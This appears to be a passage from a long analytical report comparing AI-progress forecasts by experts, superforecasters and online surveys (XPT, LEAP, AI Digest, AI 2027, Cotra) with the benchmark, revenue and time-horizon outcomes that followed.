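On MMLU, either trend would have beaten Hypermind's median of 72.5%, and the steeper one was almost exactly right. On MATH, both were far too high because they projected Minerva's single jump forward as a steady rate. Steinhardt's median for MATH was only slightly too high, much closer than either trend. Each trend uses just two scores, and nobody published these extrapolations at the time. Still, anyone who knew that the whole MATH gain had come from one model could have seen in advance that trusting the trend would help on MMLU but hurt on MATH.

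### Four outcomes with much the same cause

The four AI outcomes in the XPT were correlated, because better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and progress in the same kind of model also led to the Olympiad result. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If the four had been certain to happen together or not at all, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The actual joint probability for each group is somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters' forecasts look poor even on the more generous calculation, while the experts' could be a moderate case of bad luck.

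The tournaments also overlap. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both used MATH and MMLU, Minerva and GPT-4 affected both, and some people took part in more than one tournament. Of the three, the Metaculus tournament has the most resolved AI questions and is the one whose errors went in different directions. Later one-year surveys, such as the one that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, add newer outcomes.

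Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their views on risks by 2100, so it is little help in deciding whose longer-term forecasts to believe. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

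## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT collected forecasts over a few months in 2022. In June 2025 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, began surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about AI roughly every month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues describe the first three waves. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

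Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' 2023 survey took, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. For many of the numerical questions, participants give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts.

Employees of leading AI developers made up 18% of those invited to join the panel but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so a different mix would probably have produced about the same medians.

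### What panelists saw before they answered

Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, LEAP panelists usually see the latest value of whatever they are forecasting, and sometimes its history as well.

| Question | Background that panelists saw |
|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 19% in April 2025, with a link to Epoch AI's chart of earlier scores |
| AI's part in solving a Millennium Prize problem | One of the seven problems solved since 2000 |
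| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | An estimate of 0.27%, and Waymo's 250,000 paid rides a week |
| Number of white-collar jobs | Growth of 1.61% in the year to May 2024 |
| Share of scientific papers whose abstracts mention AI methods | Yearly charts from 1985 to 2022 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% |

Panelists who forecast FrontierMath scores below the trend could see the trend, so they probably departed from it on purpose, though nobody asked them to write down an extrapolation before adjusting it. For white-collar jobs, the median expert forecast 2% growth by the end of 2030. Growth of 1.61% a year would compound to about 10% over six years, while Murphy and colleagues' own linear trend gives 6.8%. The experts' forecast is below both baselines, but the size of the adjustment depends on which one is used.

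The last row of the table shows how a wrong starting value can hide an error of judgment. The 2% starting value came from an early draft of a study, and a later draft put the same figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the outcome was 5.7%, so their forecasts were too low. But they had expected the share to double from the 2% they were shown, and it rose only about 40% from the later draft's midpoint. On the log scale, their growth forecast was too high by 0.36 and their starting value too low by 0.72. If the midpoint is roughly right, they overestimated how quickly people would take up AI at work.

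### FrontierMath

In mid-2025, panelists forecast FrontierMath scores. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best score had been 1.03% in June 2024. The table compares the median expert forecast with two extrapolations from that score and the April 2025 score of 19%. One extends the trend linearly in percentage points, and the other linearly on the logit scale.

| Date | Median expert | Same rise in points | Same rise in logits | Outcome |
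|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 34% | 77% | 40% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 77% | Over 99% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | Over 100% | Over 99% | 94% by September 2026 |

The experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 were reasonably good. They were nine points too low, but the logit trend was 37 points too high, so damping it as the experts did made the forecast more accurate. The outcome also fell inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%.

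The longer forecasts were much less accurate. On the logit scale, the median expert's forecasts rise by about 0.9 a year for the rest of 2025, 0.5 a year in 2026 and 2027, and 0.3 a year after that. The actual rise between the end of 2025 and September 2026 was more than 4 a year. The logit trend would have given 98% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%, though it had been far off nine months earlier. The typical expert had put only a 25% chance on a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed 93% more than four years before that date.

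A trend through two scores is an unreliable baseline, especially when one score is 1%, which is a handful of right answers on a test with hundreds of problems. But the experts' forecasts were also well below the simpler trend in percentage points rather than logits. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts. The public's forecasts were lower still, at 27%, 38% and 50% for the three dates.

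### LiveCodeBench Pro

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so AI had passed that forecast within days of the survey closing. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

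A reader of the institute's post points out that these percentages come from a set of only 15 problems, and that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, GPT-5.2's 33% to five, and 53% to eight. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more right about 16% of the time by luck, but eight or more only about 0.4%. The question also counts the best result from any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely to count. Luck could explain some of GPT-5.2's lead over the forecast, but it is a poor explanation for 53%.

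The baseline was less informative here than for FrontierMath, because the leading models had each solved only one problem in 15 and there was hardly any trend to extend. The experts predicted about 30% of the rise in logits that followed. Most of them probably didn't know that a much stronger model was about to appear.

### The Millennium Prize question

In the second wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. OpenAI solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

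The only baseline on the screen was the human record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's first two answers nearly match the first two figures. This may be a coincidence, but Murphy and colleagues report that many people with low forecasts, and few with high ones, argued from the historical rate. That rate describes mathematicians working without modern AI, so it omits the effect of AI, which the question was about.

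For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. Part of this disagreement came from the question's resolution rules. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, reports a solution, and the prize requires a wait of at least two years after publication. Several panelists lowered their early forecasts for this reason. The 2027 question could therefore still resolve "no", and a low forecast would then score well despite having underestimated what AI could do.

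### Time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The latest value was 1.5 hours. They also gave a year by which AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The doubling times below are calculated from the median forecasts, using the middle of the year as the date for the second question.

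| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 89 months |

From 20 April to the end of December is about 8.4 months. The median expert and superforecaster therefore expected time horizons to double about every seven months, as they had over the long run since 2019. A four-month doubling time would have given

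1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours.

Evidence for the faster rate was easy to find. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. METR also warned in the note that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have given the recent rate less than full weight, but the median panelist seems to have given it almost no weight.

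On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The horizon appeared to double in 18 days because METR measures models some time after their release, so the 1.5 hours shown to panelists described an older model. Treating that figure as current makes the panel's forecasts look less cautious than they were. If it dated from late February, for example, the forecast covered 10.3 months instead of 8.4. The experts' implied doubling time would then be 8.7 months, and a four-month doubling time would have given about 9 hours.

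METR's measurement of Mythos is still its latest, and it is 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours. If METR publishes nothing longer before the end of the year, that forecast will resolve as slightly too high, even though newer and probably stronger models have appeared since. The forecast's measured accuracy may therefore depend as much on METR's capacity to test models as on what the models can do. Todd, who is on the panel and forecast 6 hours, thinks his figure is on track.

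The last column of the table is harder to defend. The experts' two medians imply that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to almost three years as soon as 2026 ends. At a steady seven months, the horizon would pass eight hours in September 2027. The median expert may be a different person for each question, and some experts may have read "eight hours or more" as including much longer projects. Even so, the pattern matches the FrontierMath forecasts, where the median expert expected progress to stay fairly close to a simple trend for a few months and then slow sharply.

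### When AI would beat superforecasters

Another question was about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Half are "dataset questions", which it generates from data series such as interest rates and share prices, and half are "market questions", which it takes from prediction platforms. Forecasters receive a Brier score (lower is better), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions they answered.

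*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation suggested they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The panel answered a few months later. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median forecasts that AI would beat the superforecasters' score in 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The expert and public medians were outside the extrapolation's 95% interval, and the superforecaster median was at or beyond its edge.

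In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares the extrapolated dates with the months in which, according to the institute, AI matched superforecasters. The three extrapolations are separate fits, so the overall date need not fall between the other two.

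| Questions | Extrapolated in October 2025 | Parity reached |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| All | November 2026 | July 2026 |

A straight-line extrapolation was off by no more than four months each time. This accuracy was partly luck, because the market trend depended on models that had learned to repeat the market's forecast when their instructions included it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

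Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human score comes from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. No current AI has answered the same questions as those superforecasters, so the two are compared through a chain of older models. Good Judgment also objects that many market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, can be answered from a database, and that the leading systems may still be copying prices.

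*The copier line*, an independent analysis, partly answers the copying objection by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting only the market price. On an index where higher is better, it puts Cassi's system 5.67 points above that score and superforecasters 4.67 points above it. Each difference is statistically significant when tested alone, but neither is after correcting for the 527 forecasters in the analysis. Cassi's system therefore does not appear to be only copying, but the evidence that anyone on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, can beat the market is weak.

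The institute accepts some of the other objections. It says the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. ForecastBench asks only about the future, so it avoids a problem that *AI forecasting in 2026* finds in several earlier claims of parity, which tested models on questions that had already resolved and risked leaking the answers to them.

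The panel's question was about AI beating superforecasters, and the institute says its results fit parity better than a lead. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. In a test of equal accuracy with superforecasters, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, which gives no reason to think they differ, while the xAI and DeepMind systems had values of about 0.15 and could well be somewhat worse. If parity counts, all three of the panel's medians were years too late, and the extrapolation was much closer. The question is still open if it requires a clear lead. The superforecasters' market score is uncertain by about 0.017 either way, so an AI that had just matched it would need roughly another year at the 2025 rate of improvement to lead by more than that margin. That would be in 2027, still earlier than every group's median.

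### The reasons panelists gave

Panelists also explained their answers, and these explanations are the closest thing in LEAP to a record of the adjustments. Murphy and colleagues grouped them by whether the forecast was high or low, but did not count how many people gave each reason. Because people can also think of a reason after choosing a number, the explanations are better evidence of what experts considered than of what influenced their forecasts.

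People on both sides of the FrontierMath question cited the S-curve. Some with low forecasts said that the fastest progress was over and the curve would soon flatten. Others expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%. The second group was right about the shape of an S-curve with a maximum of 100%, which is steepest at 50% and rises about 1.6 times as fast there as at 19%. The curve could have been about to flatten only if AI was heading for a ceiling far below 100%, and nobody quoted by Murphy and colleagues named such a ceiling.

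Many of the lower forecasts rested on specific obstacles:

- There was too little high-quality mathematical writing to train on.
- Language models could not produce the conceptual creativity that advanced mathematics requires.
- AI companies had little commercial reason to work on mathematics.

These are legitimate reasons to adjust a forecast under the OTexts rule, since a trend line contains none of this information. But the quoted panelists seldom said when an obstacle would begin to slow progress, or by how much. On FrontierMath, at least, none of the obstacles slowed progress in time. People with higher forecasts had already replied that mathematical answers are easy to check, so developers could train models by rewarding correct answers and would depend less on human writing.

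Specialist knowledge did not always help. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do the kind of creative work the Millennium Prize problems need, and that its new results would be very easy for leading researchers. This may have been a fair description of AI in 2025, but using it as a forecast meant assuming that the kind of work AI could do would not change in the next two years.

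Simple arithmetic sometimes gave better forecasts. One panelist noted that FrontierMath scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months. Continuing that rate from April gives 40% at the end of 2025, which was the actual score. Another panelist looked at how quickly scores had risen on older benchmarks such as MATH and concluded that FrontierMath could reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028. Even this forecast was too slow, but it was well above the median expert's 55% for the end of 2027.

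One panelist recorded both an extrapolation and an adjustment for driverless cars. Waymo had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Extrapolating that rate gave 1.4% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The panelist then raised these figures because Tesla might deploy five times as many cars. The median expert forecast 7% and 20%, so the 2027 forecast was five times the extrapolation. Superforecasters forecast 2% and 8%, a little above the extrapolation for 2027 and well below it for 2030. Neither date has arrived, so the forecasts can't be checked yet. The experts adjusted the trend sharply upward for this measure of use, but they damped the trends in test scores.

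Experts made a similar adjustment for scientific papers. The share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that mention AI methods in their abstracts grew roughly tenfold in the 37 years to 2022. Experts expected it to grow about tenfold again in only eight years, from about 3% to about 30%. Some panelists pointed out that most of the earlier growth came after 2015, so a baseline starting then would be much steeper and the adjustment much smaller. Others kept their forecasts low because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention in an abstract. In that case, the measured share could be low even if researchers used AI very heavily.

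The ForecastBench explanations show that forecasters can give an early date without being optimistic about AI. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date of the three groups. According to Good Judgment, several of them said that the rules of the test favoured AI, because many systems enter every two weeks and one would eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. One superforecaster expected the last part of the gap to be the hardest for AI to close, because it would require excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

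### The corrected scenario question

The first wave also included a broad question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator and handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

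That was a mistake, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance of very fast progress, and that 46% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario if it happened and nobody would if it didn't. The expected share is then 23%, even though the expert gives very fast progress a 50% chance. Another expert might be certain that opinions will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" whatever happens. The institute has since corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

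The scenarios also measure low expectations poorly, because panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose. That scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a general household robot.

The panelists' explanations show that the same trend can lead to different answers. Two panelists extended METR's time horizons to 2030 and reached nearly the same result, AI that could do software tasks that take people weeks or months. One thought this mostly matched the moderate scenario, while the other cited it in support of the rapid one.

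## One-year forecasts and scenarios graded

The median LEAP expert expected progress to slow within a year or two. Another group of forecasters follows AI closely, mostly expects fast progress, and publishes numerical forecasts for the year ahead, many of which already have known outcomes. If experts err mainly by adjusting steep trends downward too far, this group should do better, though it could also overestimate progress.

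### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest invited readers to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047.

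OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened. Where o3 raised the starting scores a lot, the table uses the higher ones. The last column gives *a*, the predicted change divided by the actual change, with a no-change forecast as the baseline. Changes are measured in logits for percentages, logarithms for revenue and plain differences for RE-Bench. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

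| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (55% before o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 24% (2% before o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 |
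| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 4.6 |

On the five benchmarks, two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. A few dozen people explained their answers, and their explanations suggest what went wrong. On Cybench, many did not extend the existing trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic published a high score.

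Respondents also overshot on SWE-bench Verified, though their arguments there were better. They wrote that reasoning models suited its coding tasks, that companies trained hard for it, and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with all three points but can't fully explain why scores stopped near 80%. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, so faulty questions probably did not cap scores that low.

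The median FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. The median was about 30% below the eventual outcome before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards, so later forecasters overreacted slightly to one striking result but were still closer. One Epoch AI employee expected a score clearly above 50% and later thought he had read too much into o3.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the outcome. That is close to perfect calibration, but it is based on only five outcomes and the roughly one-third of respondents who gave intervals. On revenue, 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored about the same (p = 0.39).

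The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons, though the median respondent gave that only a 30% chance. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. But OpenAI's criteria also covered models that give meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon models would do this.

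### Why the revenue forecast was half the outcome

Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Monthly revenue rose throughout 2025, so anyone who forecast the year's total revenue instead would have answered too low. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much. Of 33 written explanations, nine referred to annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, misread the question, but Planned Obsolescence notes that she multiplied the starting value by a growth factor, so her answer was the same either way.

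The starting value was a bigger problem. The survey's $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. Respondents' median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the figure they saw, while actual growth from the December total was 4.8-fold. On the log scale, the total error was −0.64, with −0.31 from the outdated starting value and −0.33 from underestimating growth, so nearly half of the forecasters' apparent caution came from the figure in the survey question.

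Many respondents extrapolated revenue growth of two- to threefold a year. That fit OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures Project. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion. Tripling OpenAI's revenue and multiplying Anthropic's by ten gives $25.5 billion, much closer to the outcome than the $19.2 billion from tripling both. Applying a single growth rate to the total leaves out the acceleration that occurs as the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share.

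Public concern, by contrast, grew 1.4-fold, while the median respondent expected it to grow 4.4-fold. A no-change forecast would have been much more accurate. Respondents expected fairly similar growth in revenue and public concern, but the two grew at very different rates. Harvey and Reimers found this pattern in their chart experiments. Revenue measures use and grew faster than respondents expected, which also qualifies the idea that experts underestimate capability and overestimate use.

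### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding at the leading American company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group chose what it thought most likely for the main points, then added details it knew were individually unlikely. He leaves open whether "most likely" meant the mode or the median. The distinction matters because the scenario reached artificial general intelligence earlier than either man's median at the time of publication, which was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

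To grade the scenario, the group estimates a pace multiplier for each measure, which is in effect

pace = scenario time covered / calendar time elapsed

If the world takes ten months to get as far as the scenario does in six and a half, progress is running at 0.65 times the scenario's pace. The group projects later events by stretching the scenario at the same rate. The scenario has coding fully automated in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take about 32 months (21/0.65), so full automation would arrive around December 2027.

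The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The group averaged across categories such as compute and revenue so that compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

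The benchmark prediction was the least accurate. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The company's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

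The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which of two curves is used. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error, so the forecast that readers saw was much too fast. The model that the group had meant to show was almost exactly right, since the time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from that model.

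AI 2027's forecast of how much AI would speed up research also scored badly, at 17%, but this had little to do with progress in 2025. The scenario started from an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. AI Futures Project lowered that estimate after a randomized trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was only about as high as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply quoted on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributes the low score mostly to this revision. In a reply to another reader on its own site, the group calls the grade arguably too harsh.

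In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% and used 75% for its projections. Part of the rise came from new rules that dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. The group's largest error was now on public concern about AI, because the poll it used showed no increase. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues discuss whether to exclude this measure, since AI capabilities do not depend on public opinion. Excluding it would raise the pace again.

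The qualitative predictions also have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project judged that coding agents developed much as its scenario described, but that rival companies were within about two months of the leader, rather than three to nine months behind as the scenario predicted. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects under state direction in mid-2026, but it had apparently not done so by August 2026. The group grades its own work, and others might judge it more strictly.

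A pace below 100% means the scenario was too fast, but its authors' median forecasts could still be too slow. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario has one arriving in March 2027, so his median corresponds to about 37% of the scenario's pace, far below what the group has measured so far.

### Did the authors overreact to recent data?

The group has published enough dated forecasts to show how its views have changed. The table gives its median forecasts for when AI will match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project reported in April.

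| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Within three months, Kokotajlo reversed about 60% of the delay he had added to his forecast since publication, and Lifland about 40%. Such a reversal can suggest overreaction, since forecasters who weigh news correctly should not be able to predict their next revision. But one reversal is weak evidence, and the earlier delay had several causes. Lifland moved his date later because of METR's trial and the group's corrections to errors in its model. Kokotajlo moved his because a colleague's arguments impressed him and he also thought events were running behind the scenario.

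The time-horizon trend, the group's main quantitative evidence, makes the delay harder to defend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the doubling time during 2025 was roughly 3.5 months. The group was using 5.5 months until early 2026, when Kokotajlo changed to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. So for most of 2025 they seem to have given too little weight to recent data on this measure.

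In the same reversal, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the start of 2026 he expected this milestone in late 2029, about 46 months away. By a rough calculation, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings that date forward by about a year, and dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The change in doubling time was based on several models' results, but the change in required horizon was a bolder judgment, based largely on one model whose own time horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours.

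Kokotajlo and Lifland have not had to change course since, and by August their forecast dates were slightly earlier still. In that month's update, the AI Futures Project is also unusually open about its adjustments. The update introduces a simple method that starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought it would have to reach 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings.

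Even forecasters known for early dates assume slower growth than the trends they work from. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used 5, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, whose impression was that progress was slower. This moves the result from about November 2027 to May 2028. The group also assumed that Anthropic's revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, down from tenfold, because it expected a slowdown soon.

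Lifland adjusts the model's output too. In 2025 the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes and unidentified factors. He now thinks this adjustment was right. In August he again moved the date later for the same reason, though by less because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Steinhardt drew the opposite lesson from his benchmark forecasts. Unknown factors could move a date in either direction, so forecasters have to decide whether they are more likely to have missed obstacles or shortcuts.

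### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 followed a year in which she overestimated almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey. The exception was FrontierMath, where the score jumped from 2% to 24% about a week after she answered. She was too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which Planned Obsolescence describes as the reverse of the usual view.

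For 2026 she barely adjusted some trends. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend gives 169.5, and she forecast 169. For METR's 50% time horizon, where the best model was then at 4 hours 49 minutes, she forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She had raised her forecast above the long-run trend, but the faster recent trend, a doubling every four months, would have given 39 hours, only just inside her 80th percentile.

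In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the number literally because its error range was wide. She found it more convincing that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. By March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Another reason to expect acceleration, according to Planned Obsolescence, is that people can usually split a month-long software project into shorter pieces. An AI that reliably completes week-long tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing up the work.

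A horizon of 100 hours would mean a doubling about every 2.7 months, faster than any of the usual extrapolations. Nobody can check that figure yet because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit. Her original forecast of 24 hours may also go ungraded, although she has already called it too low.

Some of her other forecasts are easier to assess. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In mid-August she judged them with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

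| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Finish a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: on track | Make a film of festival quality: not met |
| Game design | Make a cheap visual novel: probably met | Make an excellent text game: not met |
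| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: met | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably met |

Cotra thought that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The lead looks smaller when the tasks are counted. Her probabilities add up to five tasks by the end of the year, and 60% of the forecast period had passed, so steady progress would have produced three. AI had completed three or four. It was well ahead in mathematics but not on the practical tasks, even though it already seems able to do everything that organizing a party requires. She points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

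### The 2026 survey and revenue so far

AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, adding questions on how much AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) describes the topics, and the outcomes depend on figures for the end of December 2026. A prediction market copied the survey's question on METR's time horizon doubling time during 2026. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months and only 5% to one above seven. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 4.9 hours in December 2025 to at least 16 hours in May 2026, doubling about every three months or less. This early evidence supports the traders' expectation of faster growth than the old seven-month trend.

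Revenue allows a fuller comparison, because several forecasters have predicted it. The outcomes for 2026 come from Todd.

| Forecast | What it covers | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | Three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra | Three companies, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
| AI 2027 | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
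| AI 2027 | Leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
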